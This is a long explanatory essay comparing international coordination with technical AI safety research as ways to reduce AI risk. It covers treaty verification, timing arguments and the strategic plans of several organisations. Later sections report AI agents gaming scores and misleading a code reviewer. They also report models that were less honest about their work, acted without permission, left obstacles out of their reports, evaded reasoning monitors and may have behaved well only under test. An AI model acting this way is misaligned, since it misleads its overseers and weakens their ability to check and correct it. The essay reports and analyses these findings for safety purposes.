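The lack of political will is a strong reason not to expect a halt soon, but a weaker reason not to prepare for one. MIRI's draft includes a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building, and the American think tank IFP recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Governments could do this work before agreeing on any limit.

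### When could development resume?

If governments did agree to stop, they would need to know when it was safe to start again, and they could learn that only through technical progress. MIRI recognised this difficulty in its 2024 update. It said that never building superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy, but that regulators might struggle to tell when they could safely proceed.

The draft treaty's conditions don't fully solve this. Researchers could build a long record of success on models below the training limit, but that record might not show how the same methods would work on a system far more capable than any human. Experts would still have to judge something nobody had tested. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* similarly argues that under Plan A, inspectors can count chips, but somebody still has to decide whether the argument for a system's safety is sound. That person may work for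 a government that badly wants the answer to be yes.

Plan A reduces the leap by raising the ceiling in steps, so that researchers can study each new generation before they build the next. But each step is also a chance to build something too capable to contain. Soares has suggested avoiding the leap altogether. Researchers would stop trying to build artificial minds from scratch and instead enhance human intelligence or copy human brains into computers. Regulators could judge success more easily, and the resulting smarter people might be able to solve alignment.

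In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a commenter said that human enhancement would be the best use of the extra decades that a complete stop would provide. Kokotajlo doubted that it mattered so much. He wrote that the enhanced people might use their abilities to build superintelligence faster, and that even with AI development banned, the whole world's intelligence was very unlikely to rise dramatically within 60 years. A small group of enhanced researchers could appear much sooner, but they would have to persuade everyone else to trust their judgement.

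A halt can precede technical safety work, but it cannot replace that work unless it lasts forever. If a treaty stopped capability research but also deprived alignment researchers of money or models to study, governments might be as unsure after twenty years as they were at the start. Anyone who puts coordination first therefore needs a plan for research during the halt.

### Does better coordination reduce other risks?

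Technical AI safety helps mainly with the danger from AI. If states got better at coordinating in general, they might also reduce their arsenals, control dangerous biological research and cut emissions. This argument from breadth gives people a reason to support coordination even if they expect alignment to be easy.

How much breadth adds depends on how large the other risks are. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses the estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which are one philosopher's judgements about the next hundred years. Suppose better coordination reduced each of four risks by a tenth:

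| Source of risk | Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe this century | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 1.0 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.33 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.01 |

Counting the other three risks would add about a third to the benefit, nearly all of it from preventing engineered pandemics. Nuclear war and climate change add little because Ord thinks humanity would probably survive them. They matter far more if we also count catastrophes from which civilisation could recover, since a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people.

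McAleese suggests that war and climate change do more harm indirectly than directly. If two great powers were fighting, or close to it, they would find it much harder to agree on AI and would have more reason to rush its development. McAleese therefore counts keeping the peace among the few policies that would help in almost any future. On this view, someone who works to improve relations between the United States and China may reduce AI risk more than nuclear risk, even if they never mention AI.

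But the coordination most needed for AI is quite specific. Knowing how to check whether a data centre is training a new model doesn't help an inspector count warheads, and a register of AI chips won't stop anyone from making a virus. General work on peace and diplomacy has broader benefits, but it may do less to produce a verified limit on AI. A funder who pays for only one of these kinds of work can't count the full benefits of both.

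A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. MIRI's draft notes that a halt would also help with mass unemployment, misuse of AI and the concentration of power, because a single limit on training would slow all of them. People who don't worry about alignment could still support a halt for these reasons. That might ease the shortage of political will, since a coalition is usually larger when its members don't all have to share the same fear.

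### Should older technologies come first?

Phil Tanny compares humanity to a teenager who wants a car but can't yet ride a moped, which makes the argument from precedent sound like common sense. We do judge whether people are ready for dangerous things by how they have handled similar ones, and humanity has needed some luck with nuclear weapons.

But the parent in Tanny's comparison can refuse to hand over the keys, and no one has that power over humanity. The people who would have to enforce the ban are the same ones who supposedly can't be trusted with the technology. If states coordinate too poorly to dismantle 12,000 warheads, they probably couldn't stop every country and company from developing AI until the warheads were gone.

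A defender can reply that it is easier to refrain from building something than to give it up. The nuclear record offers some support: almost all states without the bomb have stayed without it, while the five recognised nuclear powers have kept theirs. This makes an early ban on superintelligence more plausible than nuclear abolition. But the reply also undermines the rule that abolition should come first. If banning a new technology is easier than getting rid of an old one, states should ban superintelligence now, without waiting for nuclear abolition, and keep the ban in place if abolition succeeds.

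McAleese discusses a more flexible policy, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls differential technological development. States would slow the most dangerous technologies, including advanced AI and some synthetic biology, and speed up those that protect people. Nobody would have to wait for nuclear disarmament, but the policy would still require a great deal of coordination because it covers several technologies at once.

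### How long is too long?

Delaying superintelligence could leave humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese distinguishes between two kinds of risk. A state risk builds up for as long as people live with a danger, such as asteroids or nuclear war. A step risk comes with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligence could end the other risks, so a delay gives researchers more time to reduce one large step risk but lets the state risks build up for longer.

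McAleese guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Ord's estimates imply that state risks, which build up over time, add about 0.003% a year. On those figures, delaying superintelligence by a year to do alignment research would remove roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

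The risks from other new technologies weaken the case for delay. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers come to about 8% over the century. If we spread that evenly, which is a simplification, all the risks other than AI add about 0.09% a year. The benefit of delaying AI is still much larger than this at first, but if alignment research becomes less productive over time, the yearly benefit eventually falls below the yearly risk from other sources.

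McAleese says humanity should build superintelligence sooner if other risks exceed about 1%, but on McAleese's own numbers this break-even point should be nearly 2%. Building at once gives a 50% chance of survival, and waiting a year gives a 51% chance if nothing else goes wrong first. A 2% risk during that year would reduce the 51% to almost exactly 50%, because half of the futures lost would have ended in catastrophe anyway.

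The table extends this calculation on the assumption that AI risk starts at 50% and each year of research removes a fiftieth of the remaining risk. The first year's reduction is still one percentage point.

| Yearly risk from everything except AI | Delay that gives the best chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0.003% (state risks only) | About 290 years |
| 0.09% (with other new technologies) | About 120 years |
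| 0.5% | About 45 years |
| 1% | About 20 years |
| 2% or more | None |

The estimated number of years is only as reliable as the guesses behind it, but the best delay clearly depends on how AI risk compares with all other risk and on how quickly research reduces AI risk. If research made no progress during a halt, every extra year would only add danger.

A halt is also likely to end long before 120 years have passed. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about even odds of lasting 14 years. Alexander expects the delay to be limited by the fragility of the agreement, hidden chips and cheaper computing sooner than by nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks of it in terms of decades, not centuries. A halt could also block useful research. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that if the world had stopped AI a decade ago, biologists would not have AlphaFold, which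 predicts the shapes of proteins. MIRI's draft would exempt safe, specialised systems to try to avoid such losses, though nobody can be sure in advance which research will lead to them.

The calculation poses a problem for Tanny's rule. If researchers solved alignment in 20 years and disarmament took 200, the rule would leave humanity exposed to nuclear war and engineered diseases for another 180 years without making AI any safer. If disarmament took only ten years, the rule would allow superintelligence before anyone knew how to align it. The more dangerous nuclear weapons are, the shorter the best delay, provided that an aligned superintelligence would remove the nuclear danger. Someone who doubts that it would has much less reason to hurry.

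## What is the case for putting technical safety first?

Most people who want technical safety to come first would welcome a good treaty but doubt one will arrive in time. Some add that a treaty couldn't work without tools that engineers haven't built yet. Others hope that safe AI would help humanity coordinate, or think alignment research is advancing fast enough to solve most of the problem. Three philosophers, however, have argued that safety work could make the eventual disaster worse.

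### Work that needs nobody's permission

A few researchers with some computers can run an alignment experiment, whereas a treaty on AI needs the agreement of governments that distrust each other. If humanity is bad at coordinating, that is a reason to favour the work that depends least on it, especially if Bensinger was right that coordination reduces less risk for the same effort.

The best precedent is a training method that nearly every leading developer now uses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in 2017 by a small group from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Paul Christiano, describes how to train a system on people's judgments about which of two attempts is better. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger. Companies adopted the method without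 any government requiring it, because it made their products better. For the same reason, it helped turn chatbots into a huge business and probably sped up the race.

The example is much less informative about methods that make a product slower or more cautious, because a company that adopts one may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. OpenAI paused in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic later disclosed a pause of its own. Competing companies do sometimes give up some commercial advantage for safety, but each decides for itself how much to give up.

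A researcher who expects no agreement should consider how many developers would adopt a method as well as how much danger it removes. Suppose five developers are equally likely to cause a disaster. A cheap method that removes 30% of the danger, and that all five adopt, reduces the total by 30%. A better method that removes 90%, but that only one developer can afford, reduces the total by 18%. The cheap method is the better project unless a law or treaty makes all five developers use the expensive one. The argument from tractability is therefore strong for research on methods that most developers would adopt voluntarily, and weak for other technical research.

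### What inspectors would have to measure

A limit on AI has to refer to something inspectors can measure. They would need to know how many advanced chips exist and who holds them, where the large data centres are and what hardware they contain, and how much computing each training run uses.

The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. In training, an H100 chip can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that speed, one chip would take about 79 years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A thousand chips would take about a month, and sixteen, the most that the draft would leave unmonitored, would take about five years. But about sixty groups with sixteen chips each could also finish in a month if they worked together over the internet without losing speed, so inspectors could not completely ignore small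 holdings.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
2. The developer gives inspectors a record of its training runs, including the data and settings.
3. The inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training and check that they arrive at the saved snapshots.

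If a developer had used its chips for a secret run, it would have snapshots that matched no record. The method works only if the developer can't tamper with the chips or hide some of them, so inspectors would still need the chip tracking in MIRI's draft.

Rivals will want inspectors to learn as little as possible about them beyond whether they have complied. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* points out that verification can be narrower than investigation. An investigator might try to discover what data a developer used, while a verifier only checks whether the developer used the data it declared. The Open Skies Treaty limited aerial photography in a similar way, allowing flights over a rival's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

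The paper describes hardware methods for checking how developers use their chips as still at an early stage. If the United States and China agreed now to cap training runs, they would have to wait for engineers to finish the equipment or sign a treaty that neither could fully check. This is a good reason to start the engineering before governments are ready to agree. But it supports funding only a rather small part of technical safety, because other work, such as stopping chatbots from flattering their users, would not help inspectors count chips.

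### Tests as warning lines

Technical work could also reduce threshold uncertainty, which greatly reduced cooperation in the laboratory games. Developers already test whether their models can break into computers, help make a biological weapon or do AI research unaided. Good tests could narrow estimates of how capable a model would have to be before people might lose control of it.

Suppose governments believe that catastrophe will occur at one of the next six levels of capability, all equally likely. Moving up one level then carries a one-in-six chance of catastrophe. If research shows that the first three levels are safe, developers can go that far, but the next step carries a one-in-three chance. Each government then has a stronger reason to stop at the third level.

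Tests are better at measuring what a system can do than whether people would lose control of it. Loss of control also depends on what the system tries to do and on how well its developer has confined it. Nobody has seen a full loss of control, so researchers can't check which test results would have predicted it.

A treaty would also have to settle in advance whether crossing an agreed line means more safeguards or a stop. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest being "Critical". Its safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model meets the Critical level for hacking. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "High" level for helping AI to improve itself. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model rather than stopping, which may have been reasonable.

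### What rivals could work on together

American and Chinese researchers already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* examines which safety research their governments could share without endangering themselves. It considers the risks that joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage.

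The paper rates four areas of work against these risks. "Protocols" are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident, and "infrastructure" is shared computers and software.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
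| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

The paper concludes that protocols and verification are the more suitable areas, though it doesn't advise against the other two. The main danger in joint verification work is that one side might hide a flaw in the equipment that would let it fake compliance. The paper suggests developing the equipment in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

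These ratings measure the risks of cooperation, not its benefits. Protocols are rated less risky partly because they write down what everyone already knows. Evaluations are rated riskier partly because the most important ones, such as tests for help with biological weapons, involve the most sensitive knowledge. A government that always chose the least risky area might end up with good protocols but no way to check whether a limit was being followed. Still, the ratings weaken one excuse for delay, because defining an incident for the new channel between Washington and Beijing is work on a protocol and so carries little risk for either government.

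### Could safe AI help humanity to coordinate?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the order in which dangerous technologies should arrive. An aligned superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of advanced nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Humanity therefore has to survive two dangerous steps if nanotechnology comes first, but only one if superintelligence does. Bostrom concludes that there could be a case for hurrying superintelligence even if it were the most dangerous technology.

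For example, suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 10% risk. Humanity has an 80% chance of survival if superintelligence comes first, and a 72% chance if it comes second (0.9 × 0.8). But Bostrom adds that this reasoning assumes superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If the extra years of research cut the 20% risk to 10%, waiting would give an 81% chance of survival, slightly better than the 80% chance if superintelligence came first.

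A more urgent version of the argument starts from the risk of nuclear war. Its supporters say that trade and education have made conquest less profitable, but that the war in Ukraine showed how easily this progress can reverse, and that humanity survives each year partly by luck. They argue that a superhuman AI adviser with no national allegiance could propose better policies than any politician, and that countries that followed its advice would prosper and others would copy them. They therefore see AI as the way out of an age of existential risk and think it would be reckless to delay it.

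That conclusion requires nuclear war to be a greater existential risk than AI, but Ord estimates that the risk from nuclear war is a hundred times lower. It also assumes that the adviser would be neutral. Someone has to train the system and choose its aims, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept an adviser built in California.

A more basic problem is that the argument is circular. States need help to coordinate before anyone builds superintelligence, but a superintelligence could give that help only after somebody had built it safely. It might then help with warheads, pandemics and later AI systems, but it would come too late to help humanity manage the risks of creating it.

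Weaker systems partly avoid the circle because they can help before the dangerous step. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues had an AI system write statements meant to win support from groups in Britain who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The advantage is modest, and strangers discussing policy have far less at stake than governments negotiating over AI.

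An AI inspector might help more. It could examine everything in a rival's data centre, report only whether the rival had kept to the limit, and then erase the data it had collected. This would ease the old problem that an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance also exposes secrets. Both governments would have to be sure that the inspector would not give deliberately false reports and that nobody had hidden a flaw in it. That would require progress in technical safety, but only enough to trust a limited system with one narrow task.

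### Is alignment research fast enough?

AI systems may already be able to speed up alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic with agents that ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model. They chose ten alignment failures for which tests already existed, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests).

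For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then proposed a training method.
2. A monitor, also running on Claude, read the code. It rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent used the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
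4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests. It disqualified models that had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
5. The agents shared their results and started again.

The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed. A method that raised a model's rate of good behaviour from 60% to 90% would close 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores so that a method with no improvement on one test scored zero overall.

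According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chips, and a researcher cost $150.

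The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because each researcher had one attempt and no chance to revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, but the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Another experiment came closer to how companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker system can apparently do useful alignment work on a stronger one, at least where people have already decided what to measure.

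The monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the agents still tend to reveal it in their written reasoning, which future models might not do.

The study covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some dangerous failures may appear only during days of independent work, so each test would take far longer than 30 minutes of training. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

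OpenAI ran into a harder case a month later. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but safety tests showed that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from being lazy. A model that persists when it meets an obstacle is more useful but also more likely to overstep its instructions.

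OpenAI found the problem before release, cancelled the launch, and had a replacement seven weeks later, so an optimist can say that the system worked. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. But those seven weeks only brought alignment roughly back to the level of September's GPT-6 Astra, in a more capable system. OpenAI's safety report, as thezvi quotes it, says that GPT-6.2 did about as well as the September model on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

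The tests may also mislead. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing an impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That result is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside a test.

The newsletter Transformer reported that, by OpenAI's own account, Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide evidence against itself. Transformer also raised the possibility that Astra recognises tests and pretends to behave well in them, though OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 shows more signs than Astra of knowing when it is being tested. Anthropic also admitted that its audits before release gave no warning of the severe misalignment behind its own hacking incidents, although one of the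 causes, biased reasoning, has become less common in its models.

The evidence suggests that AI can quickly reduce a failure once there is a good test for it. But the companies' tests missed last summer's worst failures. If agents take over more of the search for remedies, finding and measuring new failures will make up more of the remaining work, and these results don't show that this work is keeping up with capability.

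### Could safety work make the disaster worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk is a safety aid, but it won't prevent the fall. It will only let her climb higher first, so giving it to her would be wrong. They argue that AI may be in the same position:

1. AI will have a serious safety failure at some point. (They suggest counting any event that kills at least 10,000 people.)
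2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety work raises the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make the outcome worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we should not do safety work. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels later. It also differs from risk compensation, because the climber need not become more careless when she gets the chalk.

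The third premise concerns the first failure, but whether safety work saves lives also depends on whether AI development continues afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has a 50% chance of a serious failure each year without safety work and a 10% chance with it. A failure in the first year kills 10,000 people, and the toll of a failure rises by 10,000 each year. Without safety work, the first failure on average comes after two years and kills 20,000 people. With it, the first failure on average comes after ten years and kills 100,000. If the first failure ends AI development, safety work therefore increases the average number of deaths. If development continues, failures over ten years kill an average of 275,000 people without safety work and 55,000 with it.

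Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar reply. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. They answer that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway with AI. A small disaster might frighten people into preventing a large one. A technology that seems safe might also attract more money and bring about the final disaster sooner.

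Last summer's incidents were far too small to count as failures by their definition, but they give some idea of how people respond. OpenAI and Anthropic added monitoring and new tests, so companies do learn something from small failures, but both also kept developing more powerful systems. Letting small disasters happen would be a bad way to prevent large ones if companies resume that development a few weeks after each one.

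Optimists reject the first premise, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. If the chance of failure were 1% this year and halved every year, the total chance over all future years would be less than 2%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safeguards always depend on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable they can become. They also argue that near-perfect safety requires very precise control, which isn't needed to cause damage. Even if AI strengthened safety and danger equally, the balance between them would fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough for safety to fail. If a yearly risk of even 0.1% always remained, failure would eventually be close to certain, but it would take nearly 700 years to become more likely than not. People could do a great deal in that time to make a failure less harmful.

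Others would reduce the damage from a failure instead of trying to prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such measures could keep up with a rapidly growing danger, and warn that they might delay some failures until AI is more powerful. They are more sympathetic to measures that both make failures less likely and help contain those that occur. Strict limits on what an AI system can access might do both.

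Two further replies are weaker. Some hope that a larger first failure would teach more, but Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies again to every later climb. Others say that the benefits of powerful AI would outweigh even a final catastrophe, but this is a very speculative bet.

The climber can also stop. She is certain to fall only because she keeps climbing, and an enforced halt would let AI developers stop while failure is still survivable. Cappelen and colleagues accept that humanity might choose not to build very powerful AI, and they mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Those measures need coordination. The argument is therefore little reason to abandon technical safety, but it is a reason to be wary of work that mainly helps developers build more powerful systems, and to prefer work, such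 as verification, that would help them stop.

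## How should effort be timed and divided between the two?

Most people would continue some work on both coordination and technical safety, but they disagree about which tasks should start now, which can wait, and who should do them. The answers depend on how much time is left before AI can cause a catastrophe, and forecasts range from months to many decades.

### When work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord described one effect that makes later work more valuable and four that make earlier work more valuable.

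The reason for waiting is what Ord called nearsightedness, which means that people see a distant threat less clearly than a close one. A researcher who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may learn that another kind mattered more, that other people would have solved the problem anyway, or that policy would have achieved more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

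Alignment work and treaty work both lose value as circumstances change. Safeguards designed in 2014 came three years before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A treaty's fixed limit on training weakens as methods improve. Export controls may also lose value, since they could give China more than a decade to build a better chip industry of its own. Trained people hold their value better because they can work on whatever problem arises.

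Course setting is the simplest of the four reasons for starting early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing course now wastes less work than changing later. MIRI's move from research to policy in 2023 was an attempt to do this. The same reasoning applies to diplomacy. According to 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If he is right, some of the time officials spend pursuing a joint treaty first is wasted.

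Self-improvement is also more useful when it comes early, because people have longer to use what they learn. In alignment, it might mean earning a doctorate, and in diplomacy, setting up a government agency that can test AI models. Ord counted only lasting improvements that need little upkeep as self-improvement. Inspection teams fit that description less well than degrees do, because inspectors' skills fade without practice.

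Researchers and campaigners can both use some labour now to gain more later by building their movements. Ord estimated that an extra hour of early movement building could very well produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

The last effect, serial depth, comes from tasks that people have to do one after another. No matter how many builders work on a skyscraper, they can't start the tenth floor before the ninth. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

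### Which has the longer chain of steps?

An AI treaty requires governments to accept that there is a danger, start talks, agree on what to limit, find a way to check compliance, sign, win approval at home and set up inspections. Extra diplomats would speed this up only a little, because most steps depend on a government changing its mind, and some depend on an election. In the ozone, climate and nuclear cases, verified limits took effect 12 to 26 years after the first talks.

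Alignment researchers can do far more in parallel, as Anthropic's agents did. But nobody can study a new kind of AI until someone has built it. Kokotajlo expects AI designs to change several times on the way to superintelligence, with pauses to reassess and some training runs restarted from scratch. He adds that a clever misaligned system might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so researchers can't rely on trial and error. He suspects that ten years would not be enough for human researchers alone, but finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster.

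Alignment may take as many steps as diplomacy, or more, but AI could speed up many of them. AI could also draft a treaty overnight, but presidents, legislatures and voters would still have to decide whether to support it. Diplomacy will probably take more years, which is a reason to begin its early steps soon. That doesn't mean it needs more people, since a long process that needs few people at each step may only need to start early.

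Governments sometimes move much faster after a crisis, as they did with the 1963 test ban, but that speed may come partly from earlier work. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues for building governments' capacity to regulate AI now, because this takes so long that waiting for certainty may leave too little time.

Ideas for verification can also take years. In July 2026 Ord told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that many people dismiss an agreement with China as impossible to verify after thinking about it for less than a day. As a counterexample, he cited the Cold War practice of cutting bombers in half and pulling the halves apart on the ground, where the other side could see them from above. Governments took time to accept destroying aircraft they had already paid for. Ord suggested that the United States and China might likewise destroy equal numbers of untracked AI chips.

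### What has changed since 2014

Ord originally advised spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks for later. He based this on a survey of 174 experts. Their median estimate was an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left roughly 25 to 35 years.

The decade he had in mind ended in 2024, so even his original timetable would now call for more direct work. Many forecast timelines have also shortened. The table compares three recent forecasts.

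| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Even chance by | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work | 2030 | 10% by 2027, 10% at some point after 2050 |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 25% after 2045 |
| Toby Ord | AI able to take over the world, with science advancing twice as fast | 2038 | 10% within 3 years, 10% after a century |

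At the later end, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The dates aren't strictly comparable because each forecaster chose a different milestone. Alexander's figures come from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, and the other two forecasts come from Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026).

The range of timelines matters more than the median. Ord argues that when well-informed people disagree this much, everyone should have "broad timelines" rather than short or long ones. Even Kokotajlo, who is often associated with the year 2027, gives a one-in-four chance that this AI arrives after the current presidential term and the next two.

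Ord's advice changes with the deadline. In a hypothetical case, a researcher can spend this year either doing alignment research or recruiting two people who then need three years of training.

| Years until the deadline | Research from working directly | Research from recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 year | None |
| 12 (Ord's median now) | 1 year | 16 years |
| 30 (roughly what he assumed in 2014) | 1 year | 52 years |

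Recruiting still looks much better on average, but it achieves nothing if the deadline comes early. If everyone in the field recruited, nobody would be doing the work itself in three years' time. The example also makes recruiting look better than it is, because it assumes that the recruits wouldn't have joined anyway and that their work is as good as hers.

Some slow projects are still worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have had without a deadline. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the same book would more likely than not come too late. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the deadline. One reason to hurry direct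 work is that fewer people do it now than will later, so each person probably adds more now.

Unlike books and doctorates, agreements can postpone the deadline. A one-year pause that governments arrange in 2028 would give every other project an extra year. This makes coordination work more valuable when time is short, even though it is less likely to succeed then.

### Preparing for early and late arrival

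Ord compares AI to a volcano near a town. Some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The mayor can't choose the date she prefers. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes early, because it would have no time to build anything. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption comes late, because it would be foolish to spend ten years with only an evacuation plan.

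Safety methods that companies could adopt within months and a working channel for reporting incidents would be useful even if dangerous AI arrives soon. Verification equipment, trained inspectors, a treaty and basic alignment research take longer and make more sense if it arrives later. Both groups include some coordination and some technical work, so a person's forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive doesn't by itself tell them which field to join.

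Ord thinks governments prepare far too little for advanced AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI risk may be betting on it too heavily. He recommends that each person specialise in one possibility while the community as a whole covers the range. A young lawyer could spend eight years rising through a foreign ministry, for example, as long as somebody else is prepared for advanced AI to arrive next year.

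If AI arrives late, the world will have changed by then. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the industry, and China may have invaded Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Ord therefore favours plans that don't rely on the current leaders. An agreement that depends on Trump and Xi getting along is useful mainly if AI arrives soon. He also warns that people who predict AI by an early date may lose credibility if that date passes without it. This would hurt campaigners more than engineers, because campaigners depend on being believed.

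### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt organizes his plans by political will instead of dates. They run from Plan A, which needs the most, to Plan E, which needs almost none. Developers have less time for safety when there is less political will, so the right research changes too.

| Plan | Who is trying | Time for safety work | Research that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Large programmes, including basic research that may take years to pay off |
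| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A focused effort on the most pressing problems |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months | Methods good enough to hand safety research over to AI quickly, even if they are untidy |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Cheap methods the team can add itself, and getting useful safety research out of the company's AI |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Very little; raising political will comes first |

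(*AI 2040* reuses some of these letters differently. Its Plan B involves sabotaging rival projects, and its Plan D is a race at full speed.)

Greenblatt advises most people to work on Plans C and D, and stresses how much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay from the safety group Redwood Research, recommends developing techniques now for a company to use on a low budget. It adds that if a careful company has fallen behind a careless one, it should perhaps put research that the careless one could copy ahead of making its own systems safer.

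Even the treaty's proponents think it is unlikely. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A at 3–15%, according to Timewell, or at 5–20% in the later 80,000 Hours interview. It considers Plan D the most likely path, at 25–50%. A large research programme that needs ten quiet years would be wasted in most of these futures, unless parts of it were useful sooner.

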